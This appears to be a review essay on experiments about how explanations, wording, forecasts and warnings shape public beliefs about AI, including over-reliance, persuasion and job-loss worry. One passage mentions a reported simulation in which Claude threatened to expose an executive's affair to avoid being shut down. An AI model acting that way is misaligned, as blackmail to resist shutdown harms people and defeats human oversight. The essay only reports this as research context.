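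In December 2025, the team randomly assigned American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The final analysis included 274 people. Each participant then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The team counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

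People who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (*p* = .045). This is a smaller change than a 42% lower chance. For someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded, 42% lower odds would reduce that chance to about 37% (0.58/1.58).

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the data fit anything from a large reduction to almost none. The team also excluded 39 of the 313 people who completed the study, nearly all for failing an attention check after the conversation. The result is so close to the usual significance threshold of .05 that a slightly different exclusion rule might have made it nonsignificant. Participants also knew that no real money was at stake, although the researchers asked them to act as if the money were real.

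Even if the effect is real, it may come from what the tutorial taught about persuasion rather than from what it taught about how models work. Learners saw examples of manipulative language, produced messages about losing weight that appealed to logic and authority, and saw how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. People who watched the history video had no such practice. A lesson about sales tricks might have worked just as well without any explanation of how models are trained.

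Fan and colleagues tested whether better AI literacy explained the resistance and found no sign that it did. Literacy scores averaged 55.2 out of 70 after the tutorial and 51.4 after the history video, but they didn't predict who gave in. The researchers think their questionnaire may not have measured the relevant change in how people respond to an AI. The lessons about persuasion may also have caused most of the resistance.

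Those literacy scores were self-ratings, which are especially hard to interpret after a tutorial. Learners rated themselves much higher on "I can explain how AI is trained and modeled from tons of data" (5.51 out of 7, against 4.41), and they may well have been right. But they also rated themselves higher at choosing tools, such as programming languages, to program an AI (4.85, against 4.10), even though the tutorial's exercises consist of choosing between pieces of text. People may have felt more able in general and so rated themselves higher on skills they hadn't practised. The researchers also asked two questions with right answers, and the tutorial group did better on them, but one was about persuasion.

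Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who did the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the history video. If the team had tested only the tutorial, they might have concluded that learning how models work makes people trust AI less. They suggest trust may have fallen because both lessons mentioned AI's limitations. The question's wording may also have contributed, since the second version began "Based on my experience in this study so far".

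Ideally, people would learn to resist bad requests and still accept good ones. After the tutorial, people were persuaded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity (an average of $72, against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43, against $61). Only about 11 people in the history group paid the agent with no cause, so one or two large payments, rather than good judgement, could account for the difference.

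### A short text about ChatGPT

Even a 15-minute tutorial is longer than most explanations people will read. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a text that took students about four minutes to read. It said that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, described its limitations with screenshots of mistakes, and gave tips for using it. A comparison group read only a short general introduction.

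In October 2024, 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools worked on eight mathematics puzzles designed for grades 7 and 8, each shown with a solution from ChatGPT. Four of the solutions were wrong. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the heaviest of five objects, each weighing less than 1,000 grams, from readings of pairs. ChatGPT's reasoning gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams.

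Students who read the full text accepted 49% of ChatGPT's wrong solutions, compared with 56% among students who read only the introduction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Out of eight decisions about whether to use ChatGPT's solution, they got about 3.4 wrong on average, compared with 3.0 for the other group. Reading the full text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT's solutions but no better at telling which ones were wrong.

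A study of 36 students is too small to support the claim in the paper's title. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the text's effect on accepting wrong solutions runs from a decrease of about 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the text might have greatly reduced over-reliance or increased it. There is better evidence that students rejected more correct solutions, but a sample this small could easily exaggerate that increase.

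Students who read the full text rated how much they had learned about how ChatGPT works at 3.37 out of 4, compared with 2.77 in the other group. They didn't report learning significantly more about its limitations, despite the screenshots. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about those.

The researchers partly blame fast thinking for students accepting wrong solutions, because students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them. But students who took longer over correct solutions also rejected more of them. People who hesitate may be more likely to reject a solution, right or wrong, in which case telling students to slow down wouldn't make them better judges.

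Earlier lessons had more success. Before ChatGPT existed, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how such lessons affect people's reliance on machine-learning models in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Puppart and Aru cite the pair's 2021 experiment, in which a short warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. These experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may find it harder to doubt a chatbot that gives fluent reasons for its answers.

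The 2021 warning was also more specific than a general account of ChatGPT because it told people when the system was likely to fail. A student who knows that ChatGPT predicts tokens still can't tell which of eight puzzles it got wrong.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found a similar problem with warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. The warnings lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and those about specific health risks lowered it further. But the warnings didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI, except for those who scored higher on a test of AI literacy. People with lower scores lost more trust than those with higher scores.

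This suggests that a warning is more useful to people who already know something about AI. But the researchers varied the warnings and only measured AI literacy, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. More confidence also doesn't guarantee better decisions.

### Showing the randomness

A website could show people that a model picks words from probabilities instead of telling them. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university both single answers from GPT-4 and sets of ten answers to the same question. They hoped that the variation would make the model seem less human and lead people to trust it more appropriately.

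They found no statistically significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed. With 19 people, most of them doctoral or master's students, only a large effect would have been easy to detect. The interviews are more informative because they show that people drew different conclusions from the same evidence. One participant saw ten similar answers and decided the model was reliable. Another thought answers with different facts showed how much the model knew, whether or not they were all true.

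Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy can work, but it fails on a question about which of three people has an older brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother. Olive is also the youngest in hers, but has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa. In a set of ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper, eight begin by saying it is Keira, and some of those then contradict themselves. Anyone who went with the majority would be wrong. To use the ten answers well, a person needs to know that a model can make the same mistake repeatedly, and seeing the answers vary doesn't teach that.

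### Two hours of practice

The most encouraging results come from a longer lesson with more practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why the models make mistakes. Then, in groups, they predicted whether a request would get a good answer, tried it, and revised the request or asked a follow-up question.

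Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop used the incomplete requests 52% of the time, compared with 67% for pupils who hadn't. The two groups used the complete requests about equally often. After using an incomplete request, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils.

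So these pupils became more selective, whereas the Estonian students mostly became more suspicious. The pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3, so the extra questioning brought only a modest improvement, and both groups scored little more than half marks even with a chatbot.

The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment, because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable. The workshop classes might already have been better at science. They also left out of the analysis 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more often absent, this would have made the workshop seem more effective than it was.

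The pupils' ratings of their own understanding and attitudes would have shown almost none of this. No single aspect of their views about AI, including trust, changed clearly after the workshop, and their self-ratings didn't predict how they behaved or how well they did. Researchers who relied on questionnaires could have concluded that the workshop achieved nothing.

The workshop doesn't show that explaining the mechanism helped, because pupils also practised the kind of checking that the researchers later measured, though on different subjects. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group that only heard the explanation and another that only did the exercises.

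Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that people need to understand how an AI system works to have a principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. They want teachers to aim for calibrated trust, meaning confidence that matches what a system can and can't do.

Someone who uses a chatbot every day can learn where it tends to go wrong without understanding how it works, if they find out when it has made a mistake. Understanding how it works is more useful when the task is unfamiliar. For example, it might tell a person why a chatbot that writes good summaries could still invent a reference. The experiments so far haven't tested whether explanations help in this way.

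Haritz and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that schools rarely explain the mechanism. They cite a review of 126 classroom activities on machine learning, which found that almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, had pupils only use a model, press buttons or apply a ready-made one. Open-ended projects in which pupils created something themselves appeared twice. Another review, of 133 activities, found that only about 3% covered both the technical and social sides of the same algorithm.

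### The missing question about progress

The table compares the experiments that explained or demonstrated how language models work. The last column shows whether the researchers asked what people expected AI to be able to do in future.

| Experiment | People | Content | Length | Main outcome and result | Expectations of progress measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 470 US adults | Video on models as machines, tools or companions, or no video | Under 5 minutes | Machine video did not change belief in mental capacities; feelings 4.98, against 4.48 with no video (1–7) | No |
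| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 604 US adults | The same videos | Under 5 minutes | Machine viewers agreed with 57% of self-contradictory responses, against 62% across all groups | No |
| Fan and colleagues | 274 US adults | Tutorial on training and persuasion, or video on AI history | About 15 minutes | 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI | No |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 Estonian students | Text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and its use, or general introduction | About 4 minutes | Accepted 49% of wrong solutions, against 56% (not significant); rejected 37% of correct ones, against 19% | No |
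| Swoopes and colleagues | 19 people at a US university | Ten answers at once, or one | Up to 4 minutes per set of answers | No significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed | No |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 French pupils | Workshop on how models work and how to question them, or no workshop | 2 hours | Follow-up questions 59%, against 28%; final score 11.4, against 10.3 (out of 20) | No |

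None of the researchers asked participants about the future of AI. Chen and colleagues told participants to rate "current" language models. Fan and colleagues asked people about their own skills, their trust and the agent they had just encountered. The French pupils answered questions about how reliable and useful ChatGPT was for schoolwork. These experiments therefore provide evidence about how explanations affect people's use of today's systems, but not about whether explanations make people expect faster or slower progress.

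Teaching people accurately about today's systems could even make their expectations of later ones worse. In October 2024, a student could have correctly learned from the Estonian text that ChatGPT failed at puzzles for 13-year-olds. If she took this as a lasting limit of systems that predict tokens, she would have been badly unprepared for September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Screenshots of mistakes go out of date quickly, so a lesson that uses them needs to include the model and the date.

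The LLMimic tutorial and the machine video also leave out training with automatic checks, the part of training that matters most for this example because it favours progress in mathematics over fiction. The tutorial covers reinforcement learning, but only the kind based on human preferences.

Researchers could test whether this omission affects expectations by showing some viewers the machine video and others a longer version that also covers automatic checks, then asking both groups for forecasts about mathematics and fiction writing. If people use what they learned, those who saw the longer version should raise their forecasts more for mathematics than for fiction. If they raise both equally, the video has probably just made them more impressed with AI.

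## Experiments that vary the wording of articles about AI

Some researchers have kept the information in articles about AI the same and changed only the wording, to test the common claim that humanlike words such as "thinks" or "decides" mislead people about what AI can do. Murray Shanahan, for example, warns in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) that treating AI systems as humanlike can lead users and developers to expect human-level performance on tasks where the systems can't match people.

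### The argument over humanlike wording

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that anthropomorphic wording oversells AI systems, so people trust and rely on them too much. They also think it hides the people responsible. "The model creates realistic video", for example, leaves out both the company that built the model and the person using it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility less clear than saying a company set up and released a system with known limitations. Bender and Inie prefer to describe what people use a system for, and to call it "good for" a task instead of "good at" it.

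The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint as early as 1976, when he mocked his colleagues' "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and then trying to convince people that it understood something.

Humanlike wording has also had defenders for decades. According to a commenter on the blog One Useful Thing, John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, argued in 1979 that it can make sense to say a thermostat mistakenly believes the room is too cold, because this explains why the furnace is on. The commenter adds that some people once objected to saying that computers have "memory" and preferred "store". Few people today would take the word "memory" to mean that a computer remembers as a person does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts humanlike terms as shorthand if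 writers make clear that they are comparing what systems do, not what systems are.

It isn't always obvious which wording is humanlike. Bender and Inie object to "AI systems need more and more power every year". But researchers who studied news articles, in work described by SciTechDaily, didn't count phrases such as "AI needs large amounts of data" as humanlike. They found that "needs" was the mental verb writers most often used with "AI".

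Humanlike wording misleads people only if it changes what they believe and makes those beliefs less accurate. An experiment can test whether wording changes beliefs by randomly assigning people to different wordings. Whether the new beliefs are less accurate depends on what the systems can do and, for words such as "feels", on whether they have mental states. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls that question one of the central open questions in cognitive science. Plain wording can also mislead people, for example when they take "it only predicts the next word" as a limit on what a model can do.

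### The same articles in two versions

Hou and colleagues ran the most thorough test of wording. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses from Americans without a background in computer science or AI, and analysed the 815 left after exclusions. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered more questions.

Two groups read about language models in a company's explainer, a news feature on how little researchers understand large models, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1-preview, a model trained to work through problems before answering. Two other groups read about recommendation systems, which suggest things such as films and products. On each topic, one group read a humanlike version and the other a plain version. A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

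To make the plain versions, the researchers replaced verbs that people associate with human activity and presented AI as a tool someone uses. For example, the news feature describes models that suddenly learned to add after unusually long training. In the humanlike version, the models "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on", while in the plain version, a model's accuracy "would be consistently low before all of a sudden improving".

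The plain versions kept some humanlike terms, such as "neural network" and "enhanced reasoning functions". Some edits also changed the meaning. In the original explainer, language models use deep learning to understand how words and sentences work together, but in the plain version, the developers gain this understanding. The experiment therefore compares more and less humanlike wording, and the two versions don't always contain the same information.

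### Little sign that wording matters

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. They treat a value above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence, and use the same thresholds for evidence of no effect.

With the two topics combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six. The closest result to an effect was that people who read the humanlike version became slightly more likely to expect AI to match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. The Bayes factor was only 1.6, and one such result among 13 could easily be chance.

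The experiment also tested part of the argument about accountability. People read about harms involving AI, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by how responsible they were. In the combined analysis, the data were at least six times more probable if wording had no effect on these rankings than if it had one. This doesn't settle whether wording affects accountability, because critics worry about articles that never mention a developer or deployer, and the ranking question mentioned one to everyone.

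The evidence against small effects is weaker. The Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the researchers thought plausible, typically up to about half a point on five-point scales. When they assumed effects half that size, only two of the seven language-model outcomes still gave moderate evidence of no effect. The researchers could therefore have missed an effect of a tenth of a point, which might matter if millions of people read similar articles.

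Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility, losing control of AI, replacing human work, safety testing and AI's effect on society. They also didn't ask what AI can do now, the subject of Shanahan's warning. If humanlike wording made people overestimate a chatbot's present abilities without changing their views on the subjects in the survey, the experiment would not have detected it.

### Explanations beside warnings

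Because of its fifth group, this experiment comes closest to a direct comparison between explaining AI and warning about it. One of the risk articles suggests that AI may soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons. Another reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The third describes a simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down.

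People who read these articles took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Their average rating fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, as it would if two people in every five moved one step. The evidence for a change was very strong, with a Bayes factor of 147,324, though a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of the change. Confidence in safety testing also fell, by 0.32, with a Bayes factor of 37. But the evidence favoured no change in expectations that AI will replace human work, by a factor of 7.

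The table shows the average change in each group. The first three outcomes use five-point scales. The last two run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.05 in the column on doctors is an increase of five percentage points among people who gave an opinion.

| Articles | People | AI's effect on society (higher is more positive) | Confidence in safety testing | Concern about losing control | AI will at least match doctors in 10–20 years | AI will replace human work (six questions) |
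|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Catastrophic risks | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

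Hou and colleagues' main analysis of the risk articles compares those 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, so it has no control group. The questions on safety testing also changed. Before reading, people judged whether testing could eliminate flaws, stop hacking and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they judged whether it could prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. The fall in confidence might therefore reflect a switch to questions that invite more doubt.

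This is less likely because the explanatory groups answered the same two sets of questions, and their confidence in testing rose. On both safety testing and AI's effect on society, the risk group's change was about half a point lower than the average change in the other four groups. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the risk articles probably caused most of this difference.

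The same comparison suggests that the articles about catastrophic risks may well have increased concern about losing control of AI, although Hou and colleagues call the change in that group inconclusive. Agreement with the statements of concern fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme. For example, people first considered whether AI can influence opinions, and later whether humans might become unable to turn it off. But agreement fell by only 0.14 among people who had read about catastrophic risks, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups.

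Concern also fell much less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. People may have answered with the system they had just read about in mind, and a program that suggests films is less frightening. Both versions of the language-model articles also warn that the technology's risks are "formidable".

The result on human work needs more caution than its Bayes factor suggests. It averages six questions, and two of them ask whether people would *want* an AI doctor or AI teachers, not whether they expect AI to be good enough. Each question on its own gave an inconclusive result for the risk group. The question about whether AI will put human experts out of work came closest to showing a change, with a Bayes factor of 2.6. The risk articles also barely mention doctors or teachers, so people had little reason to change their minds about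 them.

Of these questions, the one about doctors comes closest to measuring expectations of progress. Among people in the risk group who gave an opinion, 35% thought before reading that AI would at least match doctors at managing treatment within 10 to 20 years, and 31% thought so afterwards. In one of their articles, Hinton said he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer thought so, but he gave no new date. The language-model articles reported that OpenAI's models had gone from solving 13% of problems on a mathematics exam to 83%, but this didn't make readers expect more of AI doctors either. They may have reasoned that progress on a mathematics exam doesn't imply progress in medicine.

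The two kinds of article differ in much more than whether they explain AI or warn about it. The risk articles include a famous scientist's regrets and a blackmail plot, while one of the explainers counts the letters in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". People who answer questions right after reading about disaster may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Nobody asked them again a week later, so the shift may have faded.

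A single reading session also can't show slow effects. Most participants had already used chatbots and had probably heard for years that AI "learns" and "thinks". A few pages of plain wording could hardly undo the effect of those years. To test whether wording gradually changes what people believe, researchers would need to give them one kind of wording for months.

### Products that "understand" their users

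Bender and Inie had already helped to test whether humanlike wording makes people trust AI more. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short descriptions of 16 imaginary products, such as a restaurant app, a self-driving truck and a legal adviser for juries. The restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" in the humanlike version and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plain one. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with one of each pair described in humanlike wording, and chose which they would trust more or which they thought would give better results.

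People chose the humanlike description 51% of the time on both questions, which is within the range of chance. In the first of two studies, 64% of those who said they would trust a stock-picking app had seen its humanlike description, compared with 40% of those who chose the jury adviser. In the second study, the team changed the type of humanlike wording used for each product, and the figures were 55% and 45%. With so many products, some differences will appear by chance, but people preferred humanlike wording for the two personal assistants in both studies.

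Participants' comments suggest they cared more about what the product did. One wrote that they would trust AI more to carry goods than to carry people. Others chose whichever product they distrusted less, since the survey made them pick one.

The critics' own experiment gave little support to the claim that humanlike wording promotes misplaced trust. Bender and Inie still make that claim in their 2026 essay, and the experiment doesn't rule it out for chatbots people use every day. Their argument for describing systems accurately doesn't depend on the claim.

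Plain wording misled some people. One participant said they would trust an email assistant with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that a program "powered by automatic pattern matching" was AI. Another thought a legal program would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, when the team had just renamed them "weighted networks". Hou and colleagues' plain articles on language models may also have been harder to follow. Based on a reading test, Hou and colleagues excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the plain version and 25 of the 200 who read the humanlike version, although that difference could be chance.

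### Thinking that ChatGPT is intelligent

Any effect of humanlike wording on trust may depend on which human traits the words suggest. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how far ChatGPT had each of 20 mental capacities. Ratings averaged 59 for capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for those related to feelings, such as fear and hope.

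The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. When it conflicted with their answer, people switched 58% of the time.

People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it had more feelings took it slightly less often. People who thought it more likely to be conscious weren't more willing to follow its advice, though they said they trusted it more in general. This gap between what people say and what they do is a reason for caution about experiments such as Inie and colleagues', which only ask people what they would trust.

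A text that describes AI as having both intelligence and feelings could therefore have two effects that cancel out. That can't easily explain Hou and colleagues' result, because their humanlike articles mostly describe models as thinking, learning and reasoning, the traits associated with taking more advice. Inie and colleagues also tested words about thinking separately. On personal trust, people favoured those descriptions in the first study (56.5%) but not in the second (49.8%).

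Colombatto and colleagues didn't vary how they described ChatGPT, so their results don't show that wording affects trust. Someone may think ChatGPT is intelligent because it has often given them good answers, and may take its advice for the same reason. In this task, the advice barely improved people's accuracy, which was 62.7% before they saw it and 63.1% afterwards.

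## Experiments that present forecasts and warnings

The articles on catastrophic risk that Hou and colleagues used made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but gave them no new forecast dates. To measure the effect of a date, researchers have to give people the same warning with different years. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in March 2024, in a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults.

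### The same warning with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. They read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on their group. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone.

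According to the paper's abstract, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for a basic income, limits on automation or paying for retraining. The 2026 group might have been expected to worry most because, according to construal level theory in psychology, people think about near events more concretely than distant ones. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in views on policy.

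Combining the groups makes small effects easier to detect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the difference between any two had a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect of the date. But concern didn't generally grow as the date came closer, so the increase may have come from reading that experts expect machines to replace nurses and teachers, regardless of the year given.

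Accounts written for general readers differ on which date raised worry. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast produced more worry than the 2026 one. The abstract doesn't single out any date.

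Even if only the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group, it was not necessarily more worried than the 2026 group. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.10. With a margin of error of 0.11, only the 2060 effect would be significant, although the two effects are almost the same.

### Whether people believed the date

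Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than 2026, which is plausible. A nurse who read in March 2024 that machines could replace her within two years could easily see reasons to doubt it on her own ward, and she may then have dismissed the rest of the text too.

However, Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. Disbelief is also a less certain explanation because the median American in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey expected AGI within two years, so the 2026 date may have matched what many people already thought. Those respondents may have had something much weaker in mind than a machine that replaces nurses, though. Disbelief also can't explain why the 2060 date would make anyone worry about their own job, when a 45-year-old participant would be 81 by then.

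Researchers could test whether credibility is the problem by asking people how believable they found the date, or by attributing the same date to different forecasters. If it is, a 2026 forecast from a cautious source should worry people more than the same forecast from a company selling AI.

The timelines seem to have had little effect on when people expected automation. According to UC Merced's account, readers predicted it might come somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur didn't meaningfully change.

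The 2026 forecast has reached its target date, and schools and hospitals still employ teachers and nurses. Readers who kept their old expectations about those jobs were right to do so. But the forecast combined two claims, one about what machines would be able to do and one about whom employers would replace, and a reader could sensibly have believed one and doubted the other.

In early 2026, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Menon and Zhang's experiment asked different questions, so this figure doesn't show whether worry has grown since then.

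A repeat of the experiment at the end of 2026 would need dates of about 2028, 2032 and 2062 to be as far in the future as the original ones. The results might also differ. People have since seen some early forecast dates pass, which could make them doubt the next one, but they have also seen AI improve a great deal, which could make a near date easier to believe.

### A warning about one's own job

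The lack of any effect on policy views was not entirely surprising given Zhang's earlier study, *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences* (2022).

Information has had more effect when it was more personal. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation, which changed how much taxation and how many government handouts they wanted. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, workers watched a video of a language model doing the task they did most often in their own job. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

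A video like this lets people judge a model's work for themselves. A translator who watches a model translate a contract can see whether the translation is good without trusting anyone's forecast. But she doesn't learn how many clients will switch to the model, or when. The video may also show the model at its best, and the model may do worse on the kinds of work she does less often.

People might also have a good reason not to change their minds about policy when they are given a date. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's effects on the economy mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differ on when such AI will arrive. Someone who accepts that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 still has to decide whether displaced workers will find other jobs, and whether a basic income would help those who don't.

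Warnings without a date can change policy views, at least briefly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI. In the balanced one, he said the future was uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote AI.

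Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement also included a promise, so some of these changes may be due to what the politician proposed rather than what he predicted. The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology.

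Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of petitions. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on whether they were willing to sign one, while the optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about three points. About 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did so on the petition website.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could have missed a lasting effect of two or three points, but they would probably have detected one as large as the original 6.7 points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other political news to think about.

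Before anyone read a statement, the same survey also asked whether language models work by prediction, by a predefined set of rules, or by a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% of the control group chose the correct answer, prediction, although the researchers paid some participants for correct answers. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

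Some critics think warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

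*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

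The table shows how people who read about existential risks differed from people who read nothing. The *p*-values are adjusted for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all were false, about three would still pass the usual .05 threshold by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
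| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
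| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

Distraction would produce negative numbers in the last seven rows, and only one is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact. The result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and didn't appear in Study 3. Study 3 was the better test because it was larger and each person rated every statement, whereas people in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. But half of the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so the experiments don't rule out some distraction among British readers.

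The increase in concern about existential risks is modest on both of the study's scales. A rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale is about 6% of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest, and a rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is about 3%. The question was also muddled, since it asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person could think AI capable of causing a catastrophe and still think it very unlikely to do so.

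Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim. People who read about extinction kept their other worries, and they rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw. But people answering a survey can say they are very concerned about everything at once. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so warnings about extinction could still crowd out other subjects even if readers care just as much about them.

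### An evening at Harvard

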